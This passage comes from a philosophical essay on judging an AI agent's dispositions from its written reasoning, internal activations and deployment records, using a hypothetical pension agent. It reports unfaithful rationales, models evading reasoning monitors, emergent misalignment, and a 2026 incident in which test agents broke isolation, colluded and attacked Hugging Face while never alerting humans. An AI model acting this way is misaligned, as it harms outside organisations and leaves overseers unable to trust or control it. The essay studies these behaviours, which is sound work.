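The score also depends on which trials are counted. Mehta counted mentions in all trials, whether or not the cue had changed the answer. If the model in this example also mentioned the cue in 5 of the 60 other rationales, its score by Mehta's method would be 15%. So Mehta's 20.7% and Young's 69.7% measure different things.

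If a model rarely follows cues, there are few cases in which to check whether it acknowledges them. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes a report in which Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 used such cues much less than earlier models, which made its tests less informative. The post is more optimistic about these tests, but if a cue changes only two answers in 100, the acknowledgement rate is based on just two rationales.

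Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise the more basic objection that a rationale that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short explanation of a complicated process leaves out most of it. To test this, they had models write many rationales for the same question. When the cue was about a professor's opinion, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. For cues in formatting tags or visual marks, more attempts barely raised the chance of a mention.

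They read the improvement as a sign that many rationales that omit a factor are merely abbreviated. They acknowledge that it might also mean the model is faithful on some runs and not on others. The difference hardly matters for the pensioner, because her file contains one log entry, and a different entry that the agent might have written would not help her challenge the decision. It also matters what the agent left out. An explanation can fairly omit the time of the login, but if the instruction to cut fraud losses changed the decision, leaving it out is misleading.

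### Changing the written reasoning

A cue test compares what a model writes with what influenced its answer. Other experiments test whether the written reasoning itself affects the answer. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the final answer changed. Whether it did depended heavily on the task. If an answer stays the same when three dots replace the reasoning, the model didn't need that reasoning to reach it.

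Zaman and Srivastava replaced the model's stated reasoning with dots in cases where the model had followed a cue without mentioning it. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 72%. So stated reasoning can help produce an answer even when it leaves out a cue the model followed.

They also swapped reasoning between versions of the same question to find out how the cue took effect. In the pension case, suppose the cue is a line praising staff who keep fraud losses low. The investigator saves the reasoning the agent writes with and without the line, combines each text with each version of the instructions, and measures how often the agent stops the payment.

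| Line in the instructions? | Reasoning from a run... | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| No | without the line | 20% |
| Yes | without the line | 30% |
| No | with the line | 55% |

The *direct effect* of the line is 30 − 20 = 10 percentage points, because only the instructions differ. Its *indirect effect*, through the reasoning, is 55 − 20 = 35 points. In this example, the line affects the outcome mainly by changing the agent's written reasoning, perhaps by making it focus on the new device. Zaman and Srivastava found significant indirect effects of the professor cue in all their tests of three small models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

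This is a good argument against the view that unfaithful reasoning is merely added after a decision is made. But it only partly defends the rationale. A reader would learn from the rationale that the agent was worried about the device, and that worry would have affected its decision, but she would not learn why the agent took such a weak sign so seriously.

### Which steps make a difference

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the influence of each step in a model's reasoning. They stopped the model just before a step, let it finish 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same just after the step. The step's *advantage* is the difference:

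advantage = P(original answer, after the step) − P(original answer, before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The two sentences looked equally important, but the first made no difference. The second uncovered a sign error in a coordinate and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Steps like the second were rare, about 2% of a small model's steps on mathematics problems. Other models were bad at identifying them from the text, especially when the final answer was correct. An investigator reading the pension agent's reasoning could also easily misjudge which sentence was decisive.

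Du and colleagues also gave a very small reasoning model 100 everyday disputes in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the verdict. With a cue suggesting that the narrator was not in the wrong, the figure fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. In most of these responses, the cue seems to have determined the verdict before the reasoning began.

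However, a step can be necessary and still have no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that works out a logical formula and would reach the same result from any starting point. It has to work out each part, but because it always does, writing one down doesn't change the odds. The same could be true of a pension agent that always considers hardship. If it stops the woman's payment in 99 of 100 runs, no sentence in its reasoning can raise the probability by much. We should expect flat probabilities from an agent with a settled way of deciding such cases, so they are not evidence against a disposition, though they do mean we can't find it by looking for a turning point in the text.

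### When the task needs the reasoning

In most cue tests, the cue gives the answer, so the model can use it without any written work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested clues that take more effort to use. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether written reasoning contains enough information for monitoring, rather than everything that influenced the model. METR suggests thinking of the reasoning as a scratchpad for planning and keeping track of intermediate results. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect the clue.

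This is reassuring about complicated misconduct, because a pension agent hiding a scheme to divert payments through several accounts would probably have to work the scheme out in writing. It is much less reassuring about the woman's pension. Giving too much weight to an unfamiliar device or ignoring a note about heart medicine takes no calculation, so a model can probably do both before it writes anything.

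For this reason, moral justifications are particularly risky evidence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) warns that if a model can write a fluent moral justification that has no causal connection to its output, grading the justification may not measure the model's reasoning. A model could then get a high mark for an essay on the pensioner's dilemma even if the essay had no influence on its decision.

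Written reasoning may also become less reliable in newer models. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that its new flagship model could evade monitors that read its reasoning, although mainly when testers told it to try. The company also found a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well its tests could monitor the model's reasoning, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. An office that had checked its agent's reasoning would have to check it again after an upgrade.

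### Asking a model for weights it has learned

Cue tests ask whether models volunteer an influence. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models *can* report what guides their choices, using preferences that the researchers had chosen at random. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. A character named Macbeth, for example, bought flats that differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each respect, and chose the option with the higher score

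score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

where *w* stands for the weights and *x* for the option's features. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character. The training data never contained the weights themselves.

The researchers then had the models make new choices on the characters' behalf, and used these choices to estimate how heavily the models now weighed each feature. In separate conversations, where the models could not see those choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they would weigh each feature. Common sense would not help the models guess, for example, that Macbeth preferred low ceilings.

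The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they were using was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reports tracked the weights perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no guide to the weights. Before the preference training, the models' guesses had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights. The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports about some characters, which raised the correlation for the other characters to about 0.75. The correlation also rose for preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

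So models are sometimes right about what guides them, and their reports can improve. But a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Both models are also old, and the weights were for features such as ceiling height rather than moral considerations. People have less reason to deceive themselves about their taste in flats than about why they cut off someone's pension.

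Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know how the models described their preferences correctly. The models may have introspected in some sense, or the training that gave them a preference may also have given them a tendency to describe it correctly. Earlier studies also leave the mechanism uncertain. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models could learn to predict their own answers better than other models could predict them, but a model might do this by working out the answer and reporting something about it. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking, although nobody had told them that they were.

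The models in these studies described a general tendency. Plunkett and colleagues didn't ask a model to explain any single choice of flat. A pension agent might report fairly accurately that it weighs new devices heavily and still give the wrong reason for stopping this woman's payment.

### How well people know their own reasons

People also make mistakes about why they act. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often can't identify what influenced them. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the rightmost pair, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all of them denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by picking a cause that seems plausible.

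*Choice-blindness* experiments show that people sometimes give reasons for choices they did not make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps, and some explained their "choice" by citing features that only the rejected face had. Hall and Johansson later secretly reversed people's answers to a survey about moral issues, and many people defended the opposite of what they had said.

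Models that defend a position because someone falsely attributed it to them behave much as people do. Most people sometimes give mistaken explanations of their own behavior, so one such explanation doesn't show that an agent has no reasons of its own. People can also be more accurate than this. Plunkett and colleagues cite a study in which the weights people said they gave to different factors correlated at about 0.8 with the weights they used, only slightly better than the result for the models Plunkett and colleagues trained.

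Being on the right caused shoppers to choose the stockings, but nobody would treat it as a reason to buy them. Some planted cues are like this, such as a pattern in which (A) is always correct because of how the experimenter arranged the options. But a professor's opinion is a good reason to believe something, and an instruction to cut fraud losses, as in the pension log, is a reason to stop payments. A rationale that leaves out the instruction omits something the agent may have weighed, whereas one that leaves out the stockings' position omits an odd fact about the chooser's psychology.

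### The log entry and the pattern behind it

Until recently, anything that could give reasons for its acts could usually answer for them too. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a post on an online forum, argues that language models may have separated these abilities, because they imitate reason-giving whether or not anyone is there to answer for the act. One commenter replied that models can't be responsible for anything, partly because they can't make amends and nobody can rely on their testimony. These are good reasons to doubt that a model is accountable or answerable, but they bear much less on whether a model's acts can express its way of judging.

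An investigator can test the entry "protecting the customer" by changing how much the woman would benefit from having her payment stopped. Suppose the agent stops it in 70 of 100 runs. The investigator then repeats the runs, adding that the office will fully refund any pensioner who loses money to fraud. Stopping the payment now does little for the woman, though it still protects the office. If the agent was trying to protect her, it should stop the payment less often. If it still stops the payment in 70 runs and writes the same entry each time, protecting her is probably not the reason it acted on.

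She can then look for the real reason by removing the instruction to keep fraud losses down. Suppose the agent now stops the payment in only 30 runs. If the instruction never prevents a stop, it made the difference in 40 of the original 70 stops, or 57%. The log doesn't show which 40. She has good evidence that the office's losses influence the agent, but only slightly better than even odds that the instruction made the difference in the run that stopped the woman's pension.

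This defeats answerability for the act in an important sense. If the woman asks the agent to justify the stop and it says it was protecting her, she might prove that the stop didn't protect her. But she still wouldn't have addressed the reason that probably cost her the money. On Smith's view, the agent owes her a justification even if it can't report its reasons. Someone else would then have to find out what those reasons were, because the agent's own answer wouldn't reveal them.

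Even if the log misstates the agent's reasons, the investigator can still find a stable pattern in its decisions. She can vary the strength of the fraud signal, the possible loss to the office and the woman's hardship across many files, and estimate from the agent's decisions how much each one counts, much as Plunkett and colleagues did with flats. Suppose she finds that a serious possible loss counts five times as much towards a stop as serious hardship counts against one. If this ratio holds in new files and under different wording, it describes a settled way of weighing reasons, even if every log entry says that the agent puts customers first.

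If an agent's written reasons may not be the ones it acts on, she can no longer tell whether it gives hardship little weight because it is callous or because it fails to recognize the hardship. Even if the agent writes that the woman's hardship is very grave, it may write the same about any elderly customer.

### Owning reasons one cannot report

Some philosophers would deny that the investigator has found the agent's reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe held that when people act intentionally, they normally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. Richard Moran discusses people who learn about their own attitudes only from evidence, as someone might learn from her analyst that she is angry with a dead parent. The anger is real, but she is alienated from it, because she can't express it as her own view of what the parent did. By the same reasoning, weights that an investigator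 extracts from a thousand pension files might be facts about the agent, as blood pressure is a fact about a person, and explain the stop without being the agent's own reasons.

This view excuses too much, though it has some force. Smith's sincere egalitarian may not know that he treats a candidate's race as a reason not to hire her. The prejudice is still his own, and the candidate could fairly resent it. We would probably blame him less than an open racist, but we would still attribute the rejection to how he judges people.

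A defender of the view could reply that the egalitarian can learn what he has been doing and then either stand by it or try to change, and that this ability might be what makes the prejudice his. To check whether the pension agent has a similar ability, the investigator can show it her estimate of how much weight it gives each factor and ask whether it accepts that weighting. Many models would readily write that hardship should count for more, so she should also give it another twenty files in the same conversation and see whether it stops fewer payments. If it apologises but decides as before, the apology is no better evidence of its values than the log entry was. If its decisions change, it has done roughly what we would hope the egalitarian would do, although the change may not carry over to a new conversation.

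## Evidence from inside the model

An investigator who can't rely on the pension agent's own account of its reasons has to infer them from many runs. If she has access to the model's weights, she can also look at what happens inside it while it decides.

### Why look inside

A glass is fragile because of how its atoms bond and the tiny cracks in its surface. These features are present even when the glass is packed in padding, and a materials scientist can study them without breaking it. Philosophers call such features the *basis* of a disposition. If a man tears apart a styrofoam dish whenever he hears it struck, the dish may come to pieces as reliably as glass, but it has no such basis.

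Suppose the pension agent has stopped payments on 30 similar files. It may have a standing tendency to discount hardship, or those files may happen to contain wording that makes it more likely to stop payments. Now suppose the investigator finds something in the model that is active on all kinds of files and makes the agent more likely to stop payments. If it stays active even when a human officer blocks every suspension, the investigator has good reason to believe the agent has a standing tendency.

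The basis of a trait would have to be narrower than the model's weights as a whole and explain the agent's conduct across many files. An experimenter should also be able to change it without disturbing most of the agent's other abilities. Persistence alone isn't enough, because the model's fixed weights are a lasting basis for everything the agent does, including any odd reaction to a company's name.

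### Finding a trait

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait. In 2025 a group that included Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a popular way of finding these directions, which they called *persona vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method roughly as follows:

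1. Prompt the model to show a trait, such as evil, and collect its answers to some questions. Then prompt it to show the opposite.
2. Have another model score the answers, and discard any that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait.
3. Average the activations over each group of answers, and subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The model's activations average (5, 2) when it plays a callous official and (1, −1) when it plays a considerate one. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the callous direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6).

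To score a new response, the investigator multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. If the agent's activation on the woman's file is (3, 4), its score is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. The callous average scores 5.2 and the considerate one 0.2, so the agent's state looks much more like the callous official's.

This score might have nothing to do with the decision. Any file about a sick pensioner might score highly. To test whether the direction affects the decision, the investigator can *steer* the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction while the model writes. Subtracting 4 units gives (3, 4) − 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.2, 1.6), which scores 0.8. If the agent then telephones much more often, the direction influences its decisions. She should also try random directions of the same length, to check whether any disturbance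 would have this effect.

### Traits a model can show and traits it has

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the 2025 work found directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and that steering with them caused the corresponding behaviour. Prompts and further training could both move a model along these directions. An office that instructs its agent to be harsh may therefore act on the same internal feature as a developer who trains the agent to be harsh.

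The directions also persist through training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers published many intermediate versions. Persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and these early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. They differed considerably from the vectors at the end of pre-training (the cosine similarity was about 0.3), so only a rough version of the trait lasted.

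A direction for evil exists even in a well-behaved model, because a model that can continue any text must be able to write a villain's lines. The direction shows that the model can behave badly, but doesn't establish a disposition to do so, just as an actor can play Iago without being treacherous. For attributing responsibility, it matters how far the model moves in that direction when nobody has asked it to.

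*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) similarly found that models show some traits by default and others only when steered, while some traits cannot be steered by the standard method at all. It therefore rejects the popular picture of traits as sliders that anyone can adjust. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit instructions about personality overrode steering, and that neither had much effect in some tasks, such as customer service. If pension work is like customer service in this respect, the agent's manner there may be quite stable, but a general measure of its personality might not predict it.

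### The assistant and other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had the models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 characters. They averaged each model's activations for each character, then found the direction from the average character to the model's default assistant. Consultants and analysts lie towards the assistant end of this axis, and ghosts and hermits towards the other.

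A model's position on the axis partly predicts whether it will do harm. Lu and colleagues had models play a character and then made a harmful request. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered. Models playing a demon complied more often than models playing an angel, though the two characters are about equally far from the assistant.

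The researchers also tested whether the axis affects behaviour, using prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character. Models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time with these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without them. The researchers then set a minimum score on the axis and, whenever a model fell below it, added just enough of the assistant direction to bring the score back up to the minimum. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without making the models worse on four tests of ability.

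The three models Lu and colleagues studied stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but drifted from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. How close a model ended up to the persona depended mainly on the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the persona. The users were simulated, and none of the models was a frontier model or reasoned before answering.

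An agent that only checks logins would probably stay near the assistant end, but one that also answers letters from frightened pensioners might not. If the agent stopped the woman's payments after a long exchange with her, the investigator should test it after similar exchanges, because its behaviour on fresh files might reflect a different character. The investigator could also recompute the activations from the original run if the office had kept the complete text and she had the same weights. This might show that the agent was far from its usual state when it stopped the payments.

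### Whose trait it is

Marks and colleagues propose a general explanation for these results, the *persona selection model*. In this account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. As evidence, they note that internal features usually represent much the same things before and after post-training. For example, the assistant axis already exists before post-training, when it represents helpful human professionals.

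Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, treat persona directions as the basis of profiles of dispositions. If they are right, the pension agent's way of weighing hardship might belong to its persona. They argue that if language models have minds, the three leading candidates for those minds are: a single running conversation, a persona within a conversation, or a persona across the model's conversations. On the third view, the agent that stopped the woman's payments may also have handled the other pensioners' files. Those files would then be part of its own record, as well as evidence about other agents with the same make-up.

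However, Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the persona explains everything an AI assistant does. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a task the assistant likes and one it dislikes. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two results about equal chances. The assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

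They also discuss the possibility that training creates a simple "router", which picks whichever persona best serves a goal that none of the personas has. If training rewarded the pension agent for low fraud losses, a router might pick a suspicious character for files where stopping payment would save money and a kind one for the rest. The agent's harshness would then come from the router's choice of character. Even if the pattern were perfectly stable, it would be hard to say whose judgment was behind the decision to suspend the woman's pension.

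The persona selection model is also hard to test. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it did, answered that it didn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and doing it badly. They may be right, but if inconsistent behaviour can be explained as bad acting, it is hard to know what would count as evidence against the theory. In the pension case, the investigator would need an independent way to tell whether a harsh decision was in character or a failure to portray a kinder character.

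### Narrow training and broad changes

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When asked about other things, it sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, which they called *emergent misalignment*. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four open models. After narrow training on bad advice, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice.

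One interpretation is that much of a model's conduct has a common cause. Wang and colleagues looked for such a cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They called the most influential feature the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The change in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

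Vetter and colleagues found a similar feature in Gemma 3 27B that made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, a higher rate than any of their training produced. This was by far their strongest result. In the other three models, features chosen for their meaning produced average misalignment rates of only 2% to 5%, though random features produced at most 0.2%.

The context of the bad behaviour also matters. Training a model on the same insecure code doesn't make it broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. This suggests that the broader misalignment comes from what the behaviour implies about the model's character. Marks and colleagues compare this difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

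But there is probably more than one cause. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on insecure code made models talk more about control and violating privacy, while training on bad advice made them give more harmful advice. In Vetter and colleagues' study, one feature of Gemma 2 led it to demand worship, and another led it to dictate gender roles. The features that caused the most misalignment weren't always the best at removing it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effects varied across questions and could be partly predicted from a model's activations before the narrow training. So how a model goes wrong seems to depend partly on what it was like before that training.

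The other interpretation is that the source of the misalignment is too easy to replace to count as a settled trait. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by training the model on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although it left the model more likely to write insecure code, and some other bad behaviours didn't fully return to their original levels.

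These two interpretations are compatible, since a shared cause may make it easy to change many behaviours at once. Easy retraining also doesn't show that the model lacked a disposition. Heating can make a brittle blade tougher, but the blade was still brittle beforehand. Retraining may matter to whether we should blame the model, but a tendency that lasts as long as the weights stay the same is stable enough to explain what the model does before it is retrained.

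Wang and colleagues' best evidence for an inner basis comes from models that seemed well-behaved. The toxic persona feature became more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, although the model gave no misaligned answers in their main test. Further tests showed that it had become more deceptive, which suggests that the feature can reveal a disposition the main test missed. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, again without any misaligned answers. That case is less clear because misalignment appeared only in models trained on a much larger share of bad data. The feature may have indicated what further training would produce, rather than what the existing model was disposed to do.

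### Considerations the model doesn't write down

Persona research studies broad traits, but an investigator wants to know which considerations influenced the pension agent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, which Sekatskaya relies on, comes closer to showing this. Its method estimates how much an activation generally raises the chance that the model will write a given word, now or later. The researchers can then list words the model is ready to write but hasn't written.

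In safety tests, this method found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that didn't appear in the model's output. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer in a way that went against its preferences, the method found "BUT". The model may have registered an objection, but this alone doesn't show that the objection could have changed what it did.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and its internal representations included words such as "honest" and "integrity" that it was ready to write but hadn't written. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed these representations, so the unwritten considerations were influencing what the model did.

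But "honest" is the name of a value, and the experiment doesn't show how much weight the agent gives honesty relative to a competing value, or whether that weight increases with the stakes. The agent's ordinary decisions may not involve such representations. Anthropic says that Claude could still converse normally without them, although it lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

### From a trait to a way of weighing reasons

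Suppose the investigator finds a callous direction in the pension agent and confirms that adding it causes more suspensions. She still wouldn't know whether it changes how the agent weighs hardship. To find out, she could use the direction to steer the agent on two files that differ only in how much the pensioner would suffer. The figures below show how often it might stop the payment.

| | Mild hardship | Grave hardship |
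|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60% | 20% |
| Callous direction added: first possible result | 90% | 60% |
| Callous direction added: second possible result | 60% | 60% |

In the first result, the odds of a stop are six times higher on both files. The agent has become harsher in general, but it gives the difference between mild and grave hardship as much weight as before. In the second, the agent treats grave hardship as if it were mild, so the direction has changed how much hardship counts. The persona studies don't distinguish these possibilities, because they mainly measured how strongly answers showed a trait or how harmful the answers were.

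Even the second result would not show that the direction is part of how the agent weighs reasons. Enough whisky might make an official ignore hardship, but that wouldn't show how he judges cases when sober. The investigator would have to find how the model represents the medicine and the new device, trace how both affect the choice, and then show that strengthening the representation of the medicine alone makes a stop less likely, on this file and on others. An office that rents its model over the internet usually can't see the activations, so it would have to ask the developer to run these tests.

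## Records of deployed systems and of harmful incidents

An investigator who experiments on the pension agent chooses what goes into each file, and nobody loses a pension as a result. The office's own records show what the agent did when real people's money was at stake, including on files that no experimenter would have thought to invent. But nobody chose those files to be comparable, and when bad decisions are discovered, often nobody knows how many decisions the agent made in total.

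### What records leave out

Suppose 40 pensioners complain in a year that the agent wrongly stopped their payments, and all of them are right. That is an error in at least one file in ten if the agent handled 400 files, but it could be as few as one in 10,000 if the agent handled 400,000. The true rate could be much higher, because someone who is ill or confused may never complain. The office would learn more by having officers review 500 files picked at random, including files on which the agent did nothing.

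Even a reliable rate would not show how the agent weighs hardship. Suppose it stops 6% of payments in the north of the country and 2% in the south. It may be harsher to northerners, or a gang of fraudsters may be working in the north. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the records, because files from the two regions also differ in income, fraud and how local clerks write their notes. The records are more useful as a source of realistic cases. An investigator can copy a real file, change only one fact, such as the address, and see what the agent does.

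### Values in real conversations

A much larger Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), examined the values that the company's Claude 3 and 3.5 models expressed in conversations with users. The news site VentureBeat puts the number of conversations at 700,000. The researchers counted any normative consideration that a response stated or demonstrated as a value, even if the response didn't name it. They drew their list of 3,307 values from the conversations instead of starting with a questionnaire.

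Huang and colleagues found that some values, such as transparency, appeared consistently across contexts, while many others, including harm prevention, depended on the context. Claude typically supported users' prosocial values and resisted a few other values, such as "moral nihilism".

Variation of this kind isn't necessarily inconsistency. A good pensions officer talks about accuracy when she checks a date of birth and about kindness when a distressed widow calls. She would be inconsistent if she gave the same hardship different weight in two similar cases, but ordinary conversations rarely provide cases similar enough to test this. The study also recorded which considerations appeared in Claude's responses, not how much Claude would give up for them. An agent could express concern for pensioners even in letters that stop their payments.

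The successor study, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, used 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026. According to *One Model, Many Personalities*, a commentary by hilaryan (2026), the sample was spread evenly over three models and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each model-language pair, and included only tasks with no single right answer. The researchers grouped the values into 339 broader ones, then looked for a few axes to summarise them.

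The Decoder, another news site, reports systematic differences between models and between languages. It also reports that the four axes captured only about 15% of the variation that remained after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values. So Claude may express different values in two conversations that are alike in those three respects, and most of the difference could come from chance, details of the request, or stable values that don't fit on four axes. The result doesn't show that Claude lacks settled values, but a short profile of them would be a poor guide to any one answer.

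A study of records can at best approximate changing one fact at a time by using statistical controls, which only work for recorded facts. The labels are also a problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, labeled the values in each conversation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Studies of ordinary conversations contain little about serious harm, but two incidents in July 2026 provide more. Both happened during tests of hacking ability, but the AI agents acted against real organisations that had no part in the tests.

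In the first case, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test in which each had to break into a program using one particular weakness. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

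Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Most of the 500 or so board users that took no part probably never had to decide, because their runs had already ended, so about 58% is probably too low an estimate of how often an agent in this position attacks. The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board didn't face the same choice either.

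A rate of over 90% looks like a very strong disposition. However, the agents were reading each other's messages, so their decisions weren't separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of decisions and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. If *ρ* were only 0.1, the 533 decisions would tell us about as much as 10 independent ones.

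A readiness to join in when others do is itself a disposition, but peer influence makes it harder to identify which disposition an agent had. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face's systems. From then on, the attack looked more likely to succeed and a growing number of peers were taking part. Because these changes happened together, it is hard to tell which one led agents to join. An experiment could vary them separately.

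In a human mob, we may partly excuse someone who would have behaved well if a ringleader hadn't corrupted him. Here the ringleaders and followers were mostly copies of the same model, so the messages that drew agents in came from much the same tendencies as the decisions to join. The crowd's influence might be a reason to blame a single run less, but it is a much weaker reason to think well of the model. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their readiness to help.

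### What the attackers gave as reasons

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| To learn about, or get at, the program that would score them | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
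| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Few of these agents mentioned their peers as a reason. But experiments with planted cues have shown that a model can be influenced by something without mentioning it. Elsewhere in the transcripts, some agents also risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score.

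The most common reason was a false belief. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that a checker would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a checker. As with Othello, this belief explains what they did, even though the facts gave them no reason to do it.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but those that saw the problem typically continued anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part, and one kept attacking but decided not to delete or restart the company's machines. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

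In one exchange, an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The objector went by the same name as the agent that had found the credentials for getting into Hugging Face. So an agent apparently central to the attack could recognise a moral reason, and another could act on that reason when it was pointed out. If the two behaved as copies of one model would, that model resembles Fischer and Ravizza's callous wrongdoer, who sees why he should stop and sometimes can, but usually doesn't.

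This evidence has two limitations. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of it had joined the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover both. The first question matters most for establishing a disposition, because the incident shows only what the agents did in one very unusual situation.

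### Ten runs out of 122

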